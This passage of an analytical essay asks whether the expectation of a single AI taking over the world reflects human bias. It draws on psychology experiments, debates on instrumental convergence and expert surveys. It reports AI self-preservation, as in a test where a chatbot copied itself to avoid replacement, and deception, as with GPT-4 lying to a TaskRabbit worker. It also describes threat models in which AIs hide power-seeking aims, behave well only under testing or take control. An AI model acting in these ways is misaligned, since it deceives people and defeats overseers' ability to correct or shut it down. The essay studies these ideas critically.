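The cultural difference also depends on how much attention people can give to a judgment. In an experiment described by Morris and colleagues, participants heard a speaker defend a controversial political position and then judged what he really believed. American and Hong Kong participants did not differ when they could concentrate, but having to do another task at the same time made only the Americans more likely to assume that he believed what he was saying. In another experiment, time pressure made Americans blame the bull's character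 more and Chinese participants blame the herd's character more.

If the same is true of beliefs about AI, individualism should affect people who answer a survey quickly more than people who have studied the question for years. It would then explain the public's expectations better than those of AI researchers. But researchers may also have formed their first picture of AI quickly, then spent years working out its details.

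### The romance of leadership

Business researchers use the term *romance of leadership* for a similar habit of giving leaders too much credit or blame for how an organisation performs. Meindl, Ehrlich and Dukerich introduced the idea in 1985. *Leading questions* summarises their experiments, in which people were more inclined to hold the leader responsible when an organisation did extremely well or badly. Conquest of the world would be an extreme outcome, so people who imagine it might be especially quick to assume that a single mastermind was behind it.

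But the people in these experiments were explaining past events. Someone could wrongly credit every famous company's success to one person and still give sensible odds on whether a new company will dominate its industry. To support Vinding's claim, the romance of leadership would have to affect forecasts as well.

A well-known follow-up has also failed to replicate. In 1987, Meindl and Ehrlich gave 111 business students a fact sheet about a company. All the sheets had the same financial figures, but different versions credited the company's success to its leadership, its employees, changes in the market or changes in regulation. Students who read the leadership version rated the company as more profitable and less risky.

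In *The Romance of Leadership*, Hammond, Schyns and colleagues repeated the experiment with 292 business students and then with 448 working adults. Neither sample reliably supported the original result. In the combined data, participants in the leadership condition rated the company an average of 7.38 on a general positivity scale, compared with 6.88 in the regulation condition. But those who read that the employees deserved the credit rated it 7.31, almost the same as in the leadership condition. Ratings of profit, risk and overall performance did not differ significantly.

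Hammond and colleagues then ran two more experiments, with 589 and 594 adults, which compared male leaders, female leaders and market forces as explanations for either success or failure. Participants rated successful companies much more highly than failing ones, so they had evidently absorbed some of the material, but the explanation they read made almost no difference. Hammond and colleagues calculated that the explanation students read accounted for between 5.6% and 12% of the variation in the 1987 ratings, compared with between zero and 1% in the last two experiments.

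The 1985 claim could still be true despite these failures, because the 1987 experiment tested only whether people think more highly of a company's performance when they hear that its leader produced it. A person might give leaders far too much credit without thinking that their companies are safer investments. But the romance of leadership is now weaker support for an individualism bias than its fame suggests, because its best-known consequence did not appear in samples several times larger than the original.

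### How far invention is a group product

The focus on individuals is a bias only if individuals matter less than people think. The simplest evidence for this is that different people often invent the same thing independently. Henrich and Muthukrishna list calculus, radio, the telephone, alternating current and the theory of natural selection. If two people can reach the same idea separately, neither was indispensable. The parts of the idea were probably already known, and somebody was going to put them together.

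Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, argue that a society produces inventions much as a brain produces thoughts, so an invention doesn't depend on a particular genius any more than a thought depends on a particular neuron. They think inventions come mainly from luck, small improvements and new combinations of existing ideas. All three should be more common when more people are in contact and when those people know different things.

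US patents from 1880 to 1940 fit this theory. In research that Henrich and Muthukrishna describe, Winkler and colleagues found that counties with more people produced more patents per person, especially if their populations were also diverse. They measured diversity by surnames, which partly reflect a family's origins and occupations. People with the same surname also produced more patents when they lived in more diverse counties. Because inventive people may have moved to such places, Winkler and colleagues also studied immigration that depended on chance factors, such as a famine abroad or the route of a new railway.

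Even if invention is a group product, its rewards can go to a single winner. In Henrich and Muthukrishna's own example, more than a third of the cars made in the United States in 1900 were electric. In 1908 Henry Ford brought out the Model T, which was cheaper and had a longer range, and electric cars largely disappeared from American roads for a century. Ford did not invent the car, and he relied on many other people's ideas, but his company still pushed a whole industry onto a path that Henrich and Muthukrishna think was wrong.

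Simultaneous invention is also less of a problem for local takeoff than it seems, because historians can call two discoveries simultaneous even when they are a year or more apart. If a local takeoff is as fast as Hanson describes, a rival that was certain to make the same breakthrough a year later would be too late to stop the leader. The history of invention therefore gives us reason to expect close rivals, but whether they can stop the leader depends on how fast the leader is moving.

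The theory of the collective brain could even support the prediction that Vinding uses it to criticise. According to the theory, innovation depends on the number, variety and connectedness of minds, but one owner could have all of those minds. A project running a million copies of an AI system would have a large and very well-connected population of its own. Henrich and Muthukrishna's work also suggests a weakness in such a population. Copies of one system would probably think alike, and groups that are too closely connected can settle on a mediocre solution before anyone has developed a better one. A million copies might therefore be less inventive than a million different people, but they could still be far more inventive than a lone genius.

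Unlike an inventor, a leader controls what others do, so he can matter a great deal even when many other people could have had the job. If a dictator dies on the eve of a war, his successor may call it off, whereas Leibniz would still have published the calculus if Newton had died young. Even so, Meindl and colleagues open their 1985 paper by citing research suggesting that people's assumptions about the power of leaders had "vastly outstripped reality".

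We can measure the influence of national leaders by looking at those who died in office from illness or accident. Leaders often lose power because the economy is doing badly, which makes it hard to tell cause from effect, but these deaths have little to do with economic growth. If growth changes more after them than at other times, who is in charge makes a difference. We would expect the largest changes in dictatorships, where fewer people can overrule the leader. A single AI that already controlled a government or an army would resemble a dictator more than an inventor, so it would not be a bias to think that its decisions mattered a great deal.

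The historical case against heroic individuals therefore has more force against the inventing in Hanson's scenario than against the ruling.

### Would the picture be weaker in East Asia?

If Western individualism causes people to expect a single-agent takeover, that expectation should be less common in East Asia than in the West, but if the cause is evolved vigilance of the kind Vinding describes, it should be about equally common in both. This is the clearest prediction that separates the two biases, though it should be interpreted with care.

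The research on bulls and herds suggests that East Asians may imagine a single group taking over rather than a single machine. A Korean student might picture one company or one army of AI systems taking over the world, and might think of that group as having a will of its own. A survey should therefore offer at least three answers: one AI system takes control, one organisation or coordinated group of AIs takes control, or power stays divided. Lower individualism would make the first answer less common in East Asia and the second more common. It might have no effect on the third, the answer that matters most for Vinding's argument.

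Surveys that ask people in different countries how much they fear AI, trust it, or want control over it cannot test this prediction. Chinese respondents might be less afraid than Americans because they have had better experiences with technology, even if people in both countries picture AI as a single machine.

People outside the West also tell stories about heroic inventors. Muthukrishna and Henrich mention an Indian story in which Mātariśvan gives people fire and an Aboriginal Australian one in which Crow does, and say that people credit Shaka Zulu with inventing a short spear. They compare these stories to what Western children learn about Edison and the light bulb. If people everywhere tend to credit inventions to a single hero, East and West must differ only in degree. This tendency may also have little to do with individualism, because a story about one hero is easier to remember than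 a list of small improvements. Vinding grants that telling history through individuals may help people remember it.

Researchers could also test the effect of culture without comparing countries, which differ in many other ways. Morris and colleagues describe experiments with Chinese Americans familiar with both cultures. Participants saw either Chinese images, such as a dragon or the Great Wall, or American ones, such as Superman or the Capitol, then explained an ambiguous social event. Those who saw Chinese images tended to attribute the event more to a group's character, and those who saw American images more to an individual's. A researcher could show similar participants the same images and then ask who they expect to control the world after an AI takeover. Both groups would have the same mixed background and, on average, the same knowledge of AI, so a difference in their answers would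 have to come from the culture they had just been reminded of. But Morris and colleagues describe the original effect only as a trend, so an effect on beliefs about AI might be too small to detect without a large sample.

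## Whether intuitions about people carry over to machines

Upstarts and heroic inventors are human, so intuitions about them can affect what people expect of AI only if people respond to software in some of the ways they respond to one another. Experiments suggest that they often do, but most measure whether a machine seems to have a mind or seems threatening, and only a few vary the number of machines.

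### Seeing a mind in a machine

Psychologists call people's judgments about whether something can think or feel *mind perception*. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes one common theory in which these judgments have two dimensions. *Agency* covers planning, self-control and choice, and *experience* covers feelings such as pain, hunger and fear. Most people would presumably say that a newborn baby has much experience but little agency, and that a chess program has the reverse. Alertness to upstarts would depend mainly on agency, because someone who cannot plan is unlikely to take over a band.

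People can see a mind in a hypothetical AI after reading only a short description of it, without watching it boast or bully anyone. Pauketat and colleagues asked American adults to read about Corion, an imaginary "smart artificial assistant". Some read that Corion could turn itself on at any time and change its own goals, and others read that it could do neither. The first description didn't mention feelings, but people who read it rated Corion's capacity to feel and sense about 30 points higher on a 100-point scale than the others did.

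According to the theory that *computers are social actors*, people automatically apply their social habits to computers because evolution made them sensitive to social cues from any source. If so, alertness to upstarts might extend to machines. But Pauketat and colleagues note later work suggesting that these reactions depend on how often people have used a technology and how new it is, so they may be less automatic than the theory implies.

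Language may be an especially strong cue for people to imagine that an AI has ambitions. In Amanda Gefter's April 2026 Quanta Magazine essay, *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out that nobody worries that the video generator Sora will try to avoid being switched off so that it can finish a video. She thinks this is because Sora does not talk to us. If she is right, chatbots should have made people more ready to imagine an AI with ambitions than equally capable AI systems of other kinds did.

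In *The real reason we're afraid of robots* (Los Angeles Times), the psychologist Iris Berent explains the fear of a robot rebellion differently. She argues that people everywhere intuitively separate minds from matter, expecting a ball to move only when something pushes it but a person to move whenever she likes. A thinking machine doesn't fit either category, so people attribute an immaterial mind to it, find the combination frightening, and mistake their fear for a sign that the machine is hostile. This account doesn't depend on an inherited alertness to would-be rulers, and it implies that a thousand thinking machines would be at least as unsettling as one.

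### How much alarm an independent machine causes

Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, tested whether independence makes robots seem threatening. They showed people in the United States a video of robots doing various tasks. They told some participants that the robots could disregard human commands and others that the robots could only follow them. The first group saw robots in general as a greater threat to jobs, resources and safety, and to human identity and distinctiveness. That group was also more opposed to robotics research. The sample was 176 people recruited online, according to *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (2023).

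A robot that ignores orders differs from Boehm's upstart, who gives orders to people who consider themselves his equals. In the video, humans give the orders and the robot may refuse them, much as a member of an egalitarian band may refuse a bossy hunter. Participants who found this threatening could have been reacting like masters who fear that their servants might rebel. That fear would make sense in a society with servants or slaves, but we can learn little from it about alertness to upstarts, a disposition that evolved among equals.

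Pauketat and colleagues measured the effect of independence more precisely. In their first experiment, with 254 people, describing Corion as independent raised ratings of its autonomy from about 12 to 75 out of 100. But it raised ratings of the harm AI might do by only about half a point on a seven-point scale, or 0.28 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, if we picked one person at random from each group, the one who read about the independent Corion would give the higher harm rating about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the description made no difference.

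The effect was even weaker in two larger experiments. Independence explained about 1% of the variation in harm ratings among 741 people and 0.3% among 1,451. Independence did not make people more likely to support bans on advanced AI in any of the three experiments. Telling people that Corion had feelings raised harm ratings in one of the three.

These experiments may underestimate how much a domineering AI would frighten people. The independent Corion used its freedom to stop doing calculations and read about wind and heat, not to seek power. All participants then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues stopped, so they may have felt sorry for it. A story in which Corion gave orders to its colleagues would better test people's alertness to upstarts.

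Other research also suggests that having a mind does not in itself make a machine seem dangerous. In an experiment in *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025), videos persuaded some participants that robots could have conscious minds. These participants saw robots as a greater threat to human distinctiveness than the other group did (an average rating of 5.06 versus 4.08). But they saw no greater threat to safety or jobs, and expected to feel more comfortable in a shop or restaurant staffed by robots. In *Robocalypse?*, 163 German university students read about a robot called VIVA. Those who read that it was highly autonomous said they felt more conflicted about it, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once control variables were added.

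None of these experiments measured how likely participants thought it was that a machine would take control. People can feel threatened by losing a job to a robot, or by the thought that humans are not special, without expecting machines to rule them. Most of the participants were also American, and as with beliefs about AI itself, an American sample cannot show whether a reaction is inherited or learned.

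### Harm that someone intends

People generally object more to a harm when someone intended it. Courts punish murder more severely than careless driving that kills, even though someone dies in both cases. If people's attention works similarly, an AI that sets out to rule us should alarm them more than a gradual loss of control that nobody planned. Climate change is a serious danger that comes from billions of ordinary acts by people who mostly mean no harm, and a slow takeover by competing AI systems could be similar.

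If people are more upset by deliberate harm than by accidents, that could explain why they neglect the kind of erosion that Beren describes. It would not explain why they picture a single agent, because a conspiracy of AIs is as deliberate as one rogue AI. Testing the upstart-vigilance hypothesis would require comparing one agent with several, rather than an agent with an accident. People can also be more upset by deliberate harm without thinking it more likely.

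People can also see intent where there is little. Gefter's example is a story that the historian Yuval Noah Harari told on American television about a test of GPT-4, an AI model from OpenAI. The model could not solve a visual puzzle designed to keep out bots. In Harari's version, it went online and hired a worker through the site TaskRabbit to solve the puzzle, and when the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have poor eyesight. GPT-4 did make up that excuse, but the transcripts show that researchers had told it to hire someone, given it an account, a credit card and a false name, and communicated with the worker on its behalf.

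Harari left out the instructions the machine had been given, so listeners could misunderstand his account without any bias. It closely matched the one OpenAI had published. Anyone who hears that a machine hired a stranger and lied to him will reasonably conclude that it was pursuing a plan. Some of people's apparent instinct to see ambition in machines may therefore be a sensible response to misleading reports.

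### One robot or several

At a research house in Hertfordshire, England, roboticists ran only one of their three domestic robots at a time because they worried that several robots moving at once would make people uncomfortable. This is the opposite of the worry we would expect if people found a single machine especially threatening.

Experiments that compare one robot with several give mixed results. In *Three's company, or a crowd?* (Fraune, Kawakami and colleagues, 2015), participants in Japan and the United States preferred a single social robot to a group of them, but preferred a group of functional robots to a single one. An AI that seeks power seems closer to a social robot than to a functional one, because it has its own aims and has to deal with people. If so, the experiment suggests that several such AIs would be less welcome than one.

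In *Rabble of Robots Effects*, Smith, Sherrin and colleagues showed people videos of robots that resembled humans, animals or machines, either alone or in a group. The effect of number again depended on the type of robot, as seeing a group improved people's responses to robots in general for some types and worsened them for others.

The most relevant experiment is in *Threatening Flocks and Mindful Snowflakes: How Group Entitativity Affects Perceptions of Robots* (Fraune, Nishiwaki and colleagues, 2017). Entitativity is the degree to which a group seems to be a single unit. People viewed a group of robots that seemed unified more negatively than a single robot, and found it more threatening than a varied group. However, they were more willing to interact with groups than with single robots.

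This result counts against the idea that people find a lone machine most frightening. It also suggests that their fear may depend less on the number of machines than on whether they seem to be a unified force, as both a single AI and an army of identical robots could. If that also holds for beliefs about the future, people might feel much the same about one superintelligent machine as about a thousand copies of it. The upstart-vigilance hypothesis would then have to explain why people expect unity, which fear of a hostile coalition explains at least as well as fear of an upstart.

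These findings come from people rating a few robots they could see, which differs greatly from forecasting who will rule the world. In *The Influence of Robot Number on Robot Group Perception*, Wullenkord and Eyssel caution that researchers have often applied the psychology of human groups to robots without checking that it fits, and that people may not see several robots as a social group. A larger group of robots also tends to be stronger, since three robots can do more than one. Unlike any robot in a laboratory, a single AI that outweighs the world economy would be both alone and overwhelmingly strong.

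Pauketat and colleagues' results suggest a simpler reason why AI might seem like a single agent. Reading a description of one assistant changed some of their participants' answers to questions about harm, which concerned robots and AIs in general. People seem to generalise from one system to the whole technology, which Pauketat and colleagues suggest may lead them to see AI as monolithic. English encourages the same habit, because we can say "AI will take over" as if AI were one thing. Someone who agrees with that statement may never have considered whether it means one system or millions.

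### Projecting a wish to rule

Some critics think that people expect AI to seek power because they confuse intelligence with ambition. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) wrote that stories of AI catastrophe "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He argued that intelligence is the ability to find new ways to reach a goal, and that it does not determine the goal. In his view, human despots want power because natural selection shaped their brains that way, and engineers have no reason to copy that desire. He found it telling that many technological prophets never imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate.

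The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made a similar argument in their Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*. Intelligence helped our ancestors gain social dominance, so we tend to think that the two go together. Zador and LeCun suggest that we might not link them if we had evolved from elephants. Female Asian elephants live in closely cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance. Both sexes are intelligent, so intelligence cannot be why the males fight.

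The elephant example shows that an animal can be intelligent without a drive for dominance, but not that people assume otherwise. The second claim would require evidence that people who expect an AI takeover do so because they assume that intelligent things want to rule, and neither essay provides any. Even if the public makes this mistake, researchers who expect a takeover may have a different reason.

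The alleged projection also differs from alertness to upstarts, because a person who projects human ambition onto AI is wrong about what a machine wants, while a person who is alert to upstarts may only be watching for trouble. Alpha males also have rivals, some of which want their position. If people really did imagine AIs as alpha males, and did so consistently, they should expect many AIs to fight one another for the top rank. An expectation that a single AI would calmly take over the world would need some further explanation.

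### Power as a means to other ends

The best-known reply to Pinker is instrumental convergence, which does not require an AI to have a drive to dominate. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave Gefter a version of this argument, saying that a sufficiently intelligent agent that can set its own subgoals will realise that it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it.

In a 2025 lecture, Hinton described a chatbot that learned it was about to be replaced and copied itself to another server. Gefter replies with transcripts from Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems. The researchers had told the chatbot that it must promote renewable energy at all costs and that nothing else mattered. They had also given it a company email that explained the planned shutdown and how the chatbot might copy itself. Hinton told Gefter that he had relied on a paragraph in a report by the AI company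 Anthropic.

Gefter presents the test as evidence that people put the desire to survive into the machine. But in her account, the researchers told it to care about renewable energy, and copying itself was a way to keep promoting renewable energy, which is the pattern Hinton predicts. The test is still weak evidence for his argument, because the instructions removed every competing consideration and the email nearly suggested the solution. We can infer little from it about an AI with ordinary instructions and many things to care about. Two misreported stories also can't support Gefter's broader conclusion that AI systems have developed no goals of their own.

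Mitchell replies to Hinton that a person asked to get a cup of coffee doesn't try to gather all the world's resources or make sure that nobody can stop her. Mitchell thinks his argument relies on a mistaken picture of intelligence, in which an agent pursues one goal and ignores everything else. Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, similarly argues that balancing conflicting goals is part of intelligence, so an AI brilliant enough to conquer the world would not turn it into paper clips through a basic misunderstanding. But an AI could understand what people want and still not care. The coffee example shows that intelligent agents can have moderate aims, but Hinton's defenders can reply that people have them because evolution and upbringing gave them many other concerns.

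In the same essay, the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo makes the deeper objection that a system can care about survival only if its existence is precarious and it has to maintain itself, as a living body does. Self-preservation would then have to come before any goal that people might assign. He may be right about caring, but a program that blocks its own shutdown to finish a task would be hard to turn off whether or not it cared about survival.

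### The gap between useful and catastrophic

The philosopher David Thorstad sets out what the argument for power-seeking must prove. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims:

- *Goal Realization*: certain things, such as power, would help agents with many different goals in many situations.
- *Goal Pursuit*: many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
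- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Hinton's remark supports the first claim and moves quickly to the second. Thorstad gives the example of money, which would help him achieve many of his goals. He still would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. Very few people who want money or influence also want to rule the world.

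One argument for the catastrophic claim is that developers will fail to give AI the right values. Thorstad agrees that they will make some mistakes but thinks small ones would not cause a catastrophe. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would have the wrong values without being dangerous. A catastrophe would require an AI that cared far too little about disempowering people, or cared so much about something else that it outweighed the harm. He thinks language models make such extreme errors less likely because they already understand a good deal about morality. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused. This is weak evidence, since a model may describe the right action and then do something else when it has real power.

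Thorstad also examines a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021 about reward functions, which assign a value to each state an agent can reach. In a simplified version, an agent can either shut down or enter a room and settle in one of two states there. The values 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three final states in six ways, and shutdown has the highest value in only two of them. An agent that maximises reward therefore avoids shutdown in the other four. If the room had 99 states, the agent would avoid shutdown in 99% of the assignments. Turner and colleagues prove a far more general result of this kind and conjecture that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

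Thorstad replies by imagining that designers replace shutdown with *Dreamland*, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. In the simplified version, if Dreamland had 900 states and the room had 99, the agent would choose Dreamland in about 90% of the arrangements. Designers could then make AI safe just by adding harmless states. If that seems too easy, the reason is presumably that a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, and we can't use it to conclude that the agent will resist shutdown either.

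His other objection is that a real agent has one set of values, which it acquired through training. Most rearrangements of those values would make it dangerous, but that doesn't mean it was lucky to avoid them. A kind man would be a criminal under most rearrangements of his values, but his upbringing was never likely to produce them.

I think Thorstad shows that usefulness alone does not get us to catastrophe.

 

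But a single dangerous agent might be enough for a takeover. If developers trained 1,000 AI systems independently and each had a 0.1% chance of having catastrophic aims, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one had them. If only one did, the other 999 might help stop it, so the danger would depend on how strong it was compared with them.

### Selection and domestication

Zador and LeCun rely on the fact that AI did not evolve by natural selection. Hendrycks has argued, though, that competition between AI systems could be a form of natural selection and produce the same selfish drives. In *The Selfish Machine*, Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that selection does not always favour selfishness. Breeders have selected animals for docility and obedience, and AI developers can likewise keep the systems that behave well and discard the rest.

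They also point out that AI development differs from evolution in the wild. Animals inherit their traits mostly from their parents, and those traits change in small steps, whereas AI developers borrow ideas from competitors, redesign whole systems and can partly foresee the results. The more that intelligent planning directs the process, the less reason there is to expect the drives that blind selection tends to produce.

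The comparison with domestication is reassuring only if people can tell which systems are obedient. A breeder can see that a dog bites, but an AI might behave well only when someone is testing it, and developers would then select for good behaviour during tests. Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's conclusion for AIs that "go feral", meaning that they reproduce without human supervision. Such AIs could come to resist reprogramming or shutdown, much as people resist being manipulated or killed.

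### From motive to number

This dispute about motive does not settle how many agents would be involved, because Hinton's argument applies to each AI separately. If power would help one system achieve its goals, it would help a thousand others achieve theirs, and each could get in the others' way. They might fight until one won, divide the world between them, or join forces against us.

Conversely, a single AI could end up in control without any drive to dominate. People might hand it more and more authority because it governed well, or a dictator might use an obedient AI to defeat everyone else. Either could happen even if Pinker is entirely right about the psychology of machines.

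One of Pinker's other objections does concern how many agents a takeover would require. In his later essay, he argues that an AI with a will to power would be helpless without human cooperation, because it would need people to build its processors, supply its energy and connect it to the world. Boehm's upstarts had a similar problem, since a man without supporters was easy to kill. If an AI needs human helpers, a takeover would begin with a coalition, even if the AI later stopped needing its partners. Robots that could run factories and power stations would remove much of this obstacle, as would many other AIs willing to help.

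## What researchers and the public expect an AI catastrophe to look like

We need to know how many people expect a single AI to take over before we ask why they do. The critics who call this the standard picture were describing what they had read and heard in their own field. A survey would be better evidence, but most surveys measure only how likely or worrying people find an AI catastrophe, not how many AIs they think would cause it.

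A survey can show whether many people expect a single-agent takeover, but even a perfect survey can't show whether people's beliefs are biased, because a bias is a gap between those beliefs and what the evidence supports. If the evidence supports a 2% chance of such a takeover, people who put it at 10% are badly biased, even though hardly any of them expect it to happen.

### The survey that offered a single AI as an answer

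The most direct evidence is now old. In August 2020, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett sent a questionnaire to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance. They published the main results in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). The 75 people who replied had to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved. They then gave a probability to each of five scenarios and to "other scenarios":

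- *Superintelligence*: a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of complete world domination.
- *Influence-seeking*: developers accidentally train multiple AIs to seek influence, and humans permanently lose theirs once the AIs are capable enough.
- *Easy-to-measure goals*: AIs pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some influence over the future.
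- *War*: developments in AI cause or worsen a war between humans.
- *Misuse*: one or more actors deliberately use AI in a way that causes the catastrophe.

Only the first description specifies a single AI. The medians for the five named scenarios all fell between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. So the typical respondent thought that even if AI caused a catastrophe, there was at most a one in eight chance that a single AI had quickly taken over. The respondents worked on the dangers of AI, and many had presumably read Bostrom.

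Respondents did not spread their probability evenly across the scenarios, even though the medians were similar and they felt unsure (their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6). Sixty-four percent gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios, and every scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent. For the single-AI scenario, a quarter of respondents gave 5% or less and a quarter gave 20% or more. If an inherited disposition had strongly shaped these answers, respondents should have agreed more.

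Three of the scenarios involve misaligned AI taking control: superintelligence (the single-AI scenario), influence-seeking and easy-to-measure goals. The median total probability for these three was 50%, more than the sum of their separate medians. This can happen when respondents favor different scenarios. If three people are each certain of a different scenario, the median for each scenario is zero, but each person's total is 100%. Averages can be added, and each named scenario averaged between 15% and 18%, so the single-AI scenario received only about a third of the average probability given to misaligned AI taking control.

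That figure may understate how many people expected a single-agent takeover. A respondent who expected one AI to win slowly had to choose "other scenarios", because the first description includes the word "quickly". A dictator who used AI to rule the world would also be a single agent, but he would fall under misuse, along with terrorists who used AI to build a weapon without taking power. Respondents may also have read the descriptions less strictly than Carlier and colleagues wrote them. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a summary for a general audience, describes the first scenario as ending with "one (or a few)" superintelligent AIs. It also suggests that an influence-seeking catastrophe could begin when many AIs turn on people at once, or when one very important AI does, such as one that controls nuclear weapons.

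Since their first year in the field, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate of the single-AI scenario. This also seems to support the upstart-vigilance hypothesis, since newcomers may arrive with an intuition about a lone usurper and lose it as they study the field. But Carlier and colleagues warn that these respondents may instead have come to think that some other catastrophe would happen first. Almost all the other scenarios had become prominent only in the four years before the results came out, so people who joined the field earlier had little else to choose from. Respondents were also reporting their old opinions from memory.

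Carlier and colleagues advise readers to treat these results with caution. The scenarios could overlap, and some respondents were unsure what counted as a catastrophe due to AI. Carlier and colleagues meant to include cases such as a nuclear war that destroys civilisation but that a safe, advanced AI would have prevented if anyone had built one. They did not make this clear. They also regret calling the first scenario "Superintelligence", because Bostrom's book of that name describes many others.

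According to Astral Codex Ten, respondents in government and policy gave somewhat more probability to war and misuse, while technical researchers gave more to technical failures. The gap was small, with one group giving a scenario roughly 10% and the other roughly 15%. It seems that people are slightly more inclined to expect the disaster they work on, which is a more ordinary bias than an evolved one.

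### Catastrophes with many agents, or with nobody in charge

The influence-seeking and easy-to-measure scenarios both come from "What failure looks like", an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In the easy-to-measure scenario, people give AI systems numerical targets, such as reducing reported crime. The systems get very good at meeting these targets, if necessary by making crimes harder to report. As AI takes over more of the work of police forces, companies and governments, the figures keep improving while people lose the ability to see what is going wrong or to change it. There is no rebellion, and humans lose control too gradually for anyone to say when it happened.

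The influence-seeking version does include a rebellion. Developers keep the AI systems that perform well, but a system that secretly wants power also has a reason to perform well, since good performance keeps it running and earns it responsibility. Many of the systems in use might therefore have hidden aims. They would cooperate while it suited them, but if a shock weakened human control, many would turn against humans at about the same time. In Boehm's terms, this is closer to the hostile coalition that a man in a foraging band had reason to fear than to a lone upstart.

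Another researcher, Andrew Critch, describes a scenario he calls a flash economy. After a breakthrough, several AI systems become superintelligent within months, which leaves time for the new capabilities to spread from one system to another. The systems divide the Earth and the space above it among themselves to avoid conflict, and each runs a large part of some industry. In the first year, people enjoy free housing and food. By the second year, they depend on the machine economy and can no longer resist it. The systems gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until nobody can survive.

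Critch's story has the explosive growth of Hanson's local takeoff but no single winner. Other writers have imagined slow growth that still ends with one project in control. We therefore can't infer how many agents people expect to end up in charge from a survey that covers only how fast they expect AI to improve.

The most recent of the rival scenarios is *gradual disempowerment*, which Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh both developed in 2025. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) contrasts older accounts, in which AI systems rapidly seize control, with newer ones, in which disruption from AI gradually builds up until people have lost their power. David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit focused on AI's risks to society, gives the basic idea in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). He says that as AI automates more of the economy, "we are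 handing over more and more power to it".

*Why do we need social singularity?* objects that these scenarios assume uninterrupted technical progress and pay too little attention to how society affects it. If the objection is right, we should be less confident in gradual disempowerment, but that would not make a single winner likely. The contrast between gradual and sudden catastrophes is also about speed, but in practice someone who imagines people giving up power bit by bit, in thousands of offices and ministries, is probably not imagining an upstart.

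During 2026, "loss of control" became a common phrase for the danger. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. The phrase can describe one escaped AI or a whole economy of AIs. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic that September started much of the public argument, warned of "superhuman systems", in the plural. Many journalists cited an incident that summer in which, according to the Los Angeles Times, 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company. The incident gives readers an example of rogue AI that involves many agents, although they all came from one developer and some people may think of them as one thing.

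### What worries AI researchers

Much larger surveys cover AI researchers in general, most of whom do not specialise in safety. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in October 2023. They asked how likely it was that progress in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. The question doesn't mention a takeover or how many AIs would carry one out, although researchers often cite the answers as estimates of takeover risk. A respondent who expected AI to cause a nuclear war could have given a high figure. The survey used three versions of the question, one of them about the next hundred years. The median answer to each was 5% or 10%, according to the *FAQ* from AI Impacts, the research group that ran the survey.

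The same survey included eleven worrying scenarios, and more than half of them substantially or extremely concerned a majority of respondents. AI Impacts published a newer round in September 2026, based on 1,580 researchers' answers from December 2024. The Hungarian news site Portfolio summarises the results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The most common concern was that AI would make it easier to spread false information, which substantially or extremely concerned 83% of respondents, followed by AI manipulating public opinion on a large scale, at 77%. Between 69% and 72% worried about dangerous groups getting powerful tools such as engineered viruses, about authoritarian governments controlling their people, and about rising inequality.

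Concern about powerful AI with badly set goals and about AI that causes a catastrophe was much lower, at 46% and 43%. These two items are the closest to a takeover, but Portfolio's summary doesn't make clear whether either involves one system or several, so we can't use them to estimate how many researchers fear a single agent. They are relevant to Vinding's other claim, that people focus on individual AI systems and neglect institutions and large-scale problems. Most of these researchers were more concerned about the health of public debate than about powerful AI with badly set goals.

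Answers to open questions are useful here because a questionnaire that lists eleven dangers may prompt people to worry about things they rarely think of. Portfolio mentions another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk when asked for their main concern. That seems low if the idea of a single AI seizing control captures people's attention as strongly as the hypothesis suggests. But someone can worry most about false information because it is already here and still expect a single AI to rule the world in 2060.

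For a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 kinds of risk over three rounds in late 2025, seeing one another's reasons between rounds. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, 26.8% of them put weapons and cyberattacks among their top three concerns, 23.5% the centralisation of power, and 22.1% disinformation. If the experts had chosen at random, 12.5% would have picked any given risk, so the centralisation of power made the top three nearly twice as often as expected by chance.

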